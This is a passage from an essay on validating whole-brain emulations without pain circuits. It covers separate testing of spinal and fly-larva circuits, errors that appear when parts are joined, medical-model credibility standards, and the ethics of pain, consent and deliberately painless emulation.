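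Ginsberg, Lempka and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms for dysregulation of excitatory-inhibitory balance underlying allodynia*, show why this ambiguity matters. Allodynia is pain from a harmless touch. In their simplest circuit, touch fibres excite one group of neurons directly and also excite inhibitory neurons that restrain the group. Sustained firing by the restrained group represents pain. Its steady voltage is, in simplified form,

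V = V_rest + excitation − inhibition

Suppose a group of neurons fires when its voltage rises 10 millivolts above rest. In one circuit, a touch produces 12 millivolts of excitation and 10 of inhibition. In another, it produces 30 and 28. Both end up 2 millivolts above rest, so neither fires. If an injury halves the inhibition, the first circuit reaches 7 millivolts and still doesn't fire, but the second reaches 16 and does. Ginsberg and colleagues sampled thousands of parameter combinations that gave healthy responses and found that different combinations were vulnerable to different changes. Testing with harmless touch alone could not have revealed these differences.

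Gilbert, Titus and colleagues (2022) came closest to the joining step in *Surround Inhibition Mediates Pain Relief by Low Amplitude Spinal Cord Stimulation*, a study of electrical stimulation for chronic pain. They recorded from 24 axons in rats, built a separate model of such axons, and fed both the recorded and the modelled spikes into a model of the dorsal horn. On average, the two sets of spikes reduced the firing of the model's projection neurons by similar amounts, but at stronger stimulation, inhibition increased again only with the recorded spikes. Replacing a recording with a model slightly changed the result even though only two parts were joined.

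Gilbert and colleagues also recorded 215 dorsal horn neurons in eight other rats, and in some tests stimulated a nerve strongly enough to drive the fibres that carry pain signals. The rats were under anaesthesia, which suggests that testing the spinal cord separately has an advantage, because its reference data can include pain signals without an awake animal having to feel them. However, anaesthesia may alter both the cord's own activity and the signals it gets from the brain.

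Researchers can also cut the animal's tissue at the same place they cut the model. *Semi-intact ex vivo approach to investigate spinal somatosensory circuits* describes a mouse spinal cord kept working outside the body. Researchers can control its input, switch interneurons on or off, and record its output. This cord is a suitable comparison for a model of the spinal cord alone, because both lack signals from the brain. But it has to come from a different mouse if the scan must include the original mouse's intact spinal cord.

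These methods can test functions that a pain-free emulation would never use. One is windup, in which spinal neurons respond more and more strongly to repeated pain signals. *Dual contribution of ASIC1a channels in the spinal processing of pain information* (Chafaï, Delrocq and colleagues, 2023) combined a model with recordings from rat spinal neurons and found that venom peptides that block one kind of ion channel reduced windup. A model spinal cord should reproduce both windup and its reduction by the peptides, and researchers could test this without connecting the cord to a brain.

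### Escape circuits in the fly larva and the worm

When a parasitic wasp tries to pierce a fly larva's skin, the larva bends and rolls away. Ohyama and colleagues mapped a circuit for this escape in 2015. According to *Neural circuits driving larval locomotion in Drosophila*, nociceptors and vibration sensors feed a group called Basin neurons, which signal to a command neuron called Goro through two other types of neuron. *Anatomy and Neural Pathways Modulating Distinct Locomotor Behaviors in Drosophila Larva* reports that activating one kind of Basin neuron triggered rolling and inactivating it reduced rolling.

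Researchers can also compare a model's output with detailed measurements of muscle activity. He, Borjon and Tracey (2026), in *The motor pattern of rolling escape locomotion in Drosophila larvae*, activated the nociceptors with light and imaged the muscles. Of the 30 muscles on each side of a segment, 11 were consistently active during rolling, in a sequence very different from that of crawling. A model would have to reproduce this pattern as well as activate Goro at the right moment.

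Cutting the model at the neck would sever a second route that runs from the Basin neurons up to the brain and back down to Goro. *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior* describes an inhibitory neuron that runs down from the brain, and the cut would remove that connection too. A model of the nerve cord alone might therefore trigger rolling at the wrong time even if every synapse in it were correct.

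Later models have used larger networks. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) concludes that the number and strength of connections determine the model's overall response, while the exact wiring determines how inputs travel through it. Comparing only overall responses could therefore miss wiring errors.

*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) simulates 139,248 neurons of the adult fly brain without any pain or shock sensors. To punish the fly, the software directly drives dopamine neurons later in the pain pathway, usually at 100 spikes a second. These neurons signal punishment, so the model tests how the brain learns from punishment but not how an injury produces the teaching signal. If the same neurons contribute to what makes punishment unpleasant, driving them could cause suffering even without the sensors.

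In the worm, researchers could make a similar cut just downstream of ASH, a pair of nociceptors in the head, and stimulate the neurons that ASH contacts. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) describes a worm model in which researchers can swap components and delete neurons. But its modules represent wiring, neural dynamics and the body, so researchers would still need to define a boundary around the pain circuit.

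### Errors that appear on joining

Recorded inputs do not react to a model's mistakes. If a model cord fires too strongly, the recorded brain signals continue as though nothing had happened, while a real or modelled brain would respond. Suppose that a damage signal s reaches the cord, the cord sends x to the brain, and the brain sends the same amount back. The cord adds a fraction a of this reply to its output:

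x = s + ax, so x = s / (1 − a)

In the mouse, a is 0.90, so a damage signal of 1 produces an output of 10. In the model, a is 0.95. When researchers feed the model the recorded reply of 10, its output is 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, which is 5% too high. When they connect the parts, the output rises to 20, twice the correct value. If a reached 1, the output would grow without limit.

Researchers could calculate this result before joining the parts, but to predict the joined response to within 10%, they would have to measure a to within about 0.01. They would need less precision if the brain's reply inhibited the cord instead, because the same error in a would then change the joined response by less than 3%.

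The more parts there are, the less likely it is that all of them are adequate. If each of ten parts has a 95% chance of being adequate, and the chances are independent, there is a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance that all ten are. To reach 95% for the whole set, each part would need a chance of about 99.5%. The chances may not be independent, since one bad scanning method could damage several parts at once. If the individual chances stayed the same, such shared faults would make it more likely that all ten parts were adequate, but if one part failed, others would be more likely to fail too.

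The 60% figure also leaves out the connections between parts. If the ten parts have 15 connections, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the overall probability falls to about 44%. Adequate parts may also work poorly together, because a tolerable error in one can push another outside the range in which researchers tested it. Linssen and Koene warn that small effects in an emulation could have large interactions when combined.

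Training an adapter between the parts could hide a bad join, because, as the digital sphinx showed, a flexible adapter can produce the right behaviour from the wrong nervous system. It would be safer to allow only connections found in the scan and to correct any mismatch in the parts themselves.

### Where the boundary should go

Spinal cord stimulation shows how an explanation limited to one part of the nervous system can mislead. Doctors introduced the treatment in the 1960s on the theory that touch signals block pain signals within the cord. *Spinal Cord Stimulation for Neuropathic Pain* notes that this theory wrongly predicts better relief for acute pain and does not explain why relief can continue after the stimulator is off. Imaging studies have since found effects in several brain regions, including the cingulate and prefrontal cortex, and animal studies have identified a loop from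 the cord through the brainstem and back. A model of the cord could therefore match every recording from an isolated cord and still fail to predict how much relief a patient gets.

Some evidence suggests that parts of a brain can be separated more cleanly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that small, largely independent groups of neurons best describe the fly brain's predicted dynamics, so stimulating one group should have little effect on neurons outside it. Yet short paths connect almost any two neurons in the same brain. The paper does not test how far signals actually spread and leaves that to future perturbation experiments.

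Chemical signals are harder to divide than wiring. *Connectomes* describes a model built from a wiring diagram as a twin of the wiring in a single assumed state. If researchers validate the spinal cord model against anaesthetised animals and the brain model against comfortable, awake ones, they will have validated the two parts in different states, neither of which is that of an awake mouse in pain.

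### What only a joined run could reveal

Testing parts separately reduces the coverage problem most for functions that a single part carries out. Researchers could check how the spinal cord filters damage signals, whether it produces windup and whether it triggers the right reflex. They could also test neighbouring parts in overlapping pairs, such as nociceptors with spinal cord and spinal cord with brainstem, without running the complete system. This would expose many faulty connections between parts, but it would miss faults in loops that pass through three or more parts. The larger the combination tested, the harder it is to assume that nothing suffers.

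For a mouse to avoid a place where it was injured, the damage signal must reach the brain, create a memory, and change where the mouse walks the next day. The mouse's movements then determine which signals it receives, so a recording made in advance can't supply the right inputs for long. Guarding a wound creates a similar loop, because shifting weight off a paw changes the signals from that paw. To test either behaviour, researchers would have to connect the body, spinal cord and brain with the pain circuits working. If the separate parts passed their tests, the brief whole-brain runs of a staged plan would be less likely to fail because of a fault in the spinal cord. Those tests could not show that the mouse would learn to avoid what hurt it once the parts were connected.

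## How much lost fidelity is acceptable

Whether untested functions matter depends on what the emulation is for. A team studying how mice see can ignore wound guarding, unlike a team developing a painkiller. Regulators already judge medical models by whether they are good enough for a stated job, called the context of use, rather than whether they are valid in general. CMAC's *Stage 7*, a guide to approving models, describes credibility as "not absolute but context dependent".

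### Credibility rules for medical models

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure. A team first states the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, which covers what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. It then rates the model's influence on the decision and the harm a wrong decision could do. The two ratings determine the model risk, and a higher risk requires stronger evidence.

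*A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* rates the risk of relying on a model that predicts the best dose of a tuberculosis treatment. The model has little influence on the decision because clinical studies will mostly determine the dose. A wrong choice would do moderate harm, since the treatment might work slightly less well. The overall risk is therefore medium to low. The same model would carry more risk if doctors relied on it alone.

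The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the same approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms, so it would probably apply to an emulation used to test a device. In a webinar of the same name, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) advised companies to ask narrow questions about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, and by the same reasoning so is "Is this a faithful mouse?" The guidance accepts eight kinds of evidence, including behaviour that emerges without being built in, but it sets no pass mark.

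Similar rules now apply to drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026, and the FDA has also issued it as final guidance. Companies must justify each rating of low, medium or high, and the guideline recommends a separate assessment for each question. Under the same approach, an emulation that passed for one question would need a new assessment for the next.

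*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) assesses two uses of a model that predicts how metal plates for broken ribs bend. In the first, the model was the only evidence that extra screw holes would not weaken the plate. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates with new shapes, and errors of up to 10% were acceptable. Park and Lee rated the first use as riskier because nothing else would catch a mistake. They limited their conclusions to titanium plates of one family under one kind of bending.

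That limit concerns applicability, which is V&V 40's term for how close the tests are to the intended use. Applicability is the main weakness of a pain-free emulation, because the coverage problem leaves almost no evidence for uses that involve pain. When a team cannot collect the evidence it needs, a presentation on the IMAG wiki advises redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and the evidence required. For emulations, this often means using the emulation to answer a narrower question.

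### Five uses for a pain-free emulation

The ratings below are illustrations, since no regulator has assessed an emulation.

| Use | Example question | Model influence | Harm from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision research | Which neurons respond to moving stripes? | High | Low |
| Testing a sedative | What dose makes an animal unresponsive? | Medium, because clinical trials follow | High |
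| Testing a painkiller | Does the drug relieve pain after surgery? | Medium, because clinical trials follow | Medium |
| Reproducing an animal's whole behaviour | Can the emulation replace mice in most behavioural experiments? | High | Medium, but repeated in every study |
| Continuing a particular person | Will this person's memories, abilities and character survive? | High | High |

Vision research loses the least from leaving out pain. Linssen and Koene mention a study that compared a detailed model of the visual cortex with a simplified one using tests of visual acuity, which need no pain. If a pain-free emulation's responses matched recordings from a comfortable original, it could support claims about how visual neurons respond to patterns. For this work, researchers should block the nociceptors rather than simulate an opioid, which might make the emulation drowsy and change its responses.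 They could not use the results to predict how an injured mouse searches for danger. If a surgeon later used the same emulation to program an implant for blind patients, researchers would need more evidence because an error could do far more harm, but they could still collect that evidence without pain.

A sedative is a harder case because pain wakes people up. Suppose an animal's arousal is 10 when it is comfortable, each unit of the drug lowers arousal by 2, and the animal stops responding below 4. It then needs just over 3 units. If a surgeon's incision adds 5 to its arousal, it needs more than 5.5. A dose of 4 would keep the pain-free emulation unresponsive during simulated surgery, but a real animal would wake up. The emulation could therefore help researchers choose a dose for a painless brain scan, but not for surgery unless the patient's pain were completely blocked.

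How researchers remove pain also matters. If they use a simulated opioid that lowers arousal by 2, the emulation stops responding at just over 2 units, and even the dose for the brain scan is a third too low. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies V&V 40 to simulated patients used to develop devices that adjust critical care automatically. If such a device gave sedatives, its designers would need simulated patients that respond to pain, because a device tuned on patients without pain responses might give too little sedative.

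A pain-free emulation cannot show whether a painkiller relieves pain. Suppose a mouse with an irritant in its paw licks the paw for 40 seconds, and a good drug cuts this to 10. The emulation would not lick its paw whether it received the good drug, a useless one or none. It could still help answer smaller questions, such as whether the drug slows breathing in an animal that is not in pain, if the model includes the relevant receptors and a body that breathes. Researchers could test the drug's effect on pain signals in a separate model of the spinal cord.

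Even an emulation with working pain circuits might give misleading results. Viceconti and colleagues point out that applicability also depends on the gap between what a test measures and what people want to know. Patients want to know how much a pain will bother them, but if a painkiller removed only the unpleasantness, a test of reflexes would make it seem useless.

A pain-free emulation could not reproduce all of a mouse's behaviour, because that behaviour includes guarding wounds and learning from injury. Researchers could instead list the behaviours it does reproduce. They might show that it finds food, learns from sugar, sleeps and explores as real mice do. Where pain affects a behaviour, they could compare the emulation with mice whose pain had been removed in the same way. Each behaviour on the list could then support experiments on that behaviour. Later users may forget the list,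 however. A laboratory that buys a "validated mouse" to study anxiety may not notice that the validation covered only foraging.

The validation rules fit least well when the purpose of an emulation is to continue a person. V&V 40 assumes that a model informs a decision about something else, such as a rib plate, but here the emulation is itself the result. Viceconti and colleagues also insist that a model cannot be validated without data to compare it with, and after a destructive scan nobody can collect more from the original. Unlike mice, people can describe what they feel, so before the scan a person could take the whole battery of tests with and without pain relief and report what changed. A pain-free emulation could then provide good evidence that memories, language and skills had survived, but it could not show how the person would have coped with a serious injury or how years without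 pain would change them.

### Weighing suffering against knowledge

Committees that review animal experiments compare the expected harm to the animals with the expected benefit. *The multifactorial role of the 3Rs in shifting the harm-benefit analysis* (Graham and Prescott, 2015) argues that these committees should consider the severity and duration of each harm, including psychological harm. Most people combine the utilitarian view that a large enough benefit can justify some harm with the animal rights view that some treatment is wrong whatever the benefit. One proposed limit rules out intense or prolonged suffering that the animal can neither escape nor get relief from. A two-second test at a quarter of normal strength might fall within that limit, but a study of chronic pain would not.

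Graham and Prescott add that a poor animal model reduces the benefit of an experiment, because animals suffer for results that do not carry over to patients. This gives researchers a moral reason to test an emulation thoroughly, and it also means that a painful test of an emulation already known to be wrong has almost no justification.

Those who want to leave pain out while sentience is uncertain can appeal to Sandberg's precautionary principle and an argument in Bradley and Saad (2025), *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a human emulation whose makers train and test her for millions of subjective years. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that she has interests comparable to an ordinary human's, and that even 1% would be too much risk to impose without a justification, just as airlines and drinks companies may not take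 such risks with their customers.

The argument is powerful partly because of its scale. One per cent of ten million years is 100,000 years of expected experience, while one per cent of the 192 seconds of possible pain in the earlier testing plan is about two seconds. Someone who accepts the reasoning for Emma could therefore still allow a short test on a mouse. A defender of the ban could reply that laboratories rarely stop at one short test, and that a ban on all pain is easier to enforce than a limit on it.

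A ban also harms living animals. Suppose a painkiller study hurts 40 mice for ten minutes each, 400 minutes in total, and an emulation could replace them after 192 seconds of painful validation. If there is a 50% chance that the emulation feels pain, validation causes an expected 1.6 minutes of it. Moving the study into software then replaces 400 minutes of pain in mice with an expected 200 minutes in the emulation. On these numbers, brief painful tests are easy to defend, at least if a minute of pain counts equally in mice and emulations and the validation succeeds.

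But the reduction in expected pain comes entirely from the chance that the emulation feels nothing. If it certainly felt pain, the study would only move the pain from the mice to the emulation. Software is also easy to rerun. If researchers ran ten times as many trials because no mice were involved, the expected pain would be 2,000 minutes, five times what the mice would have suffered. Anyone who justifies painful validation on the grounds that it spares animals should therefore accept a limit on what researchers do with the emulation afterwards.

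The case for painful tests also depends on the context of use. Vision research doesn't need them, so even brief ones would be gratuitous. They are easiest to justify for questions about pain itself, provided the answer is worth having and researchers have already learned what they can from separate parts and from animals given the same pain relief. Scientists who withhold painkillers from laboratory animals have often argued that their data require it, and an emulation's makers would be tempted to say the same.

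### The case against building them

Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating emulations like Emma until the ethical problems are solved. Suffering is only one of the ten wrongs they describe. Emma's makers also destroy copies of her, confine her, deceive her about where she is, watch her thoughts and make her work without fair pay. Removing pain would address none of these wrongs and might add to them, because Bradley and Saad expect that disabling the "pain center" of an emulation would impair the emulation's ability to function.

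Making an emulation happy would not settle the matter either, just as having supported a colleague's pay rise earlier does not undo the wrong of punching them. The problem is worse with copies, because a pleasant life for one cannot compensate another that researchers have deleted. Saving backups instead of deleting copies only leaves more minds for somebody to look after.

Most of these wrongs come from trying to make Emma safe and obedient, which validation does not require. Researchers can compare an emulation with its original without changing its goals or lying to it, though they would still confine it, monitor it and delete faulty versions. Several of the wrongs also depend on having a human mind. A mouse has no political rights to lose and does not expect wages. The presumption against emulating humans is therefore much stronger than the one against emulating mice, where the main concerns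 are confinement, distress and death. Bradley and Saad do not claim that ethical development is impossible, and a laboratory could justify its runs more easily if it kept them few, short and comfortable.

### Consent

Unlike a mouse, a person can agree to be hurt for science, as the volunteers in the pain experiments did. But Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify Emma's treatment. She cannot agree to the process that creates her, or give informed consent while her makers deceive her. Her makers could also shape her to say yes. Because her mind keeps changing, her agreement at one stage may not last until the next. Bradley and Saad would demand stronger evidence of consent than routine medical care requires, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

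Some of these difficulties are smaller for a copy of one person. Emma's makers combined scans of thousands of people, so nobody existed beforehand who could agree to tests on her behalf. A single volunteer could agree to specific painful tests before the scan, and the emulation would remember agreeing. But the emulation would feel the pain, so researchers should ask it again before each test and let it stop the test at any time. The volunteer's earlier agreement should not override a refusal. A badly damaged emulation might be unable to stop a test, which is a reason to finish the painless tests of language and understanding first.

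Consent helps little in the early work. The usual plan leaves humans until last, so researchers would do most of their risky testing on animals, which cannot consent. Starting with human volunteers would make consent possible, but it would expose them to the worst mistakes.

### When poor validation causes harm

Keeping pain out can also harm an emulation if it leaves faults undiscovered. A scanning error might cause constant fear, nausea or confusion, none of which requires nociceptors. A Gizmodo article on the ethics of artificial minds relays the concern that early ones with deficits would "subjectively experience those deficits" and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it.

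Keepers can tell that something is wrong when a mouse flinches, squeals or guards a leg. A pain-free emulation may do none of these things. If a bug in the simulated body bent a joint the wrong way, the emulated mouse might keep walking on it, and researchers could miss both the bug and any distress it caused. Bradley and Saad note that developers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not they prevent the suffering itself. Removing pain behaviour would make an emulation more comfortable to watch even if the animal still suffered.

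*Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes relying on measurements inside the software, because behaviour can be faked and a program's states can be measured constantly. The proposal was meant for characters in virtual worlds, but it suits emulations better because researchers can compare an emulation's activity with the animal's. These comparisons are least reliable when an emulation is badly faulty, so researchers should also compare its sleep, appetite and exploration with those of living mice on the same pain relief. If the emulation stops eating and the mice do not, the missing pain is unlikely to be the cause.

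Because of these dangers, removing pain may not always be the cautious choice. A two-second painful test might reveal a fault that would otherwise cause months of distress. But to justify such a test, researchers would have to show that painless tests could not find the same fault, and painless tests could often find faults that cause fear, nausea or confusion.

### Losing pain as an improvement

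The purpose of altering a person's emulation may be to remove pain. Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, suggest sparing conscious artificial agents the unpleasantness of pain while leaving them able to feel pleasure and empathy. Their agents are not copies of anyone, so nobody would lose a former self, but an emulated person would have an original, and the correspondence rule would count the same improvement as an error.

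The rule measures likeness, though, which may not be what people want. Someone with chronic back pain would probably regard painless emulation as a cure. A marathon runner whose sense of achievement comes from finishing despite the pain might feel they had lost part of their life. A cautious person might become reckless after enough harmless accidents, and their family could find the change harder to accept than they did. Linssen and Koene describe how software could replace every neuron of one type with another version while an emulation runs. They note that some people would consider certain changes like this unethical, while others would claim them under a right to mental self-determination. If so, it makes sense to record the original's wishes before the scan and let the emulation revise them later.

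Wealth could limit that choice. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations in tiers that differ in fidelity, speed and backups. People who could afford only a low tier might live with mental or physical impairments, and some designs might cause mental disorders unknown in nature. Linssen and Koene therefore propose a legal minimum for fidelity, comparable to a human right, and a minimum set of standard tests. They would also make operators liable for defects caused by the upload and for damage from running someone at too low a fidelity.

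It is unclear how a law setting minimum fidelity should treat pain. Requiring every human capacity would forbid painless emulation even to people who wanted it, but if the law ignored pain, a company could omit the pain circuits because they were expensive to model and then advertise the omission as a benefit. The law could instead require companies to declare what they had removed on purpose, meet the full standard for everything else, and store the pain circuits in case the customer changed their mind.

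That last requirement raises the coverage problem again, because nobody would have tested the stored circuits. The company would have to test them first, with the customer's consent, or restore them gradually and let the customer stop at any point.
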